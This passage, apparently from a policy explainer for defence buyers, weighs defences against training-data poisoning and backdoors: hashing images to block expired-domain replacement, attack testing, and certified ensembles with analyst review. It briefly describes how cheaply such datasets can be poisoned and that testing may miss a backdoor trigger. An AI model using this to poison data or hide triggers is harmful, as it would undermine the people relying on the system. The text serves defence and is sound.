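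Provenance checks can stop some attacks of any size at far lower cost. Many web datasets are lists of links to images, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace the images there. The NSA cites estimates that an attacker could often gain enough control to poison such a dataset for about $1,000, and sometimes for $60. If the curator recorded a hash of each original image, the model buyer's software can reject every replacement.

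Attack testing can be used on the finished system, even if it is a large model that a contractor trained in the ordinary way and that has no useful certificate. It can also find weaknesses unrelated to poisoning. For example, a painted pattern may fool a model trained on clean data. The main limitation of attack testing is that testers may never try the trigger that activates a backdoor.

Most defense buyers should fund provenance first. It protects against tampering after the source signs the data, and the buyer needs reliable supplier records to compute a supplier-level certificate. Attack testing should come next, because it works on almost any system. A certificate for individual samples is worth buying for a narrow classifier trained by the government or under its supervision, when the likely attacker is an intruder or annotator who could change only a few samples.

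The buyer can use the certified ensemble only for decisions with serious consequences and leave routine counting to an ordinary, more accurate model. Before removing a vehicle from a list of threats, the system would also run the ensemble and require it to give the same answer with a certified radius of at least ten. If the two models disagreed or the radius was too small, an analyst would decide. An attacker limited to ten insertions or deletions in the ensemble's training data could then create extra work for analysts, but could not get a vehicle removed automatically unless the ensemble would have made the same mistake on clean data.
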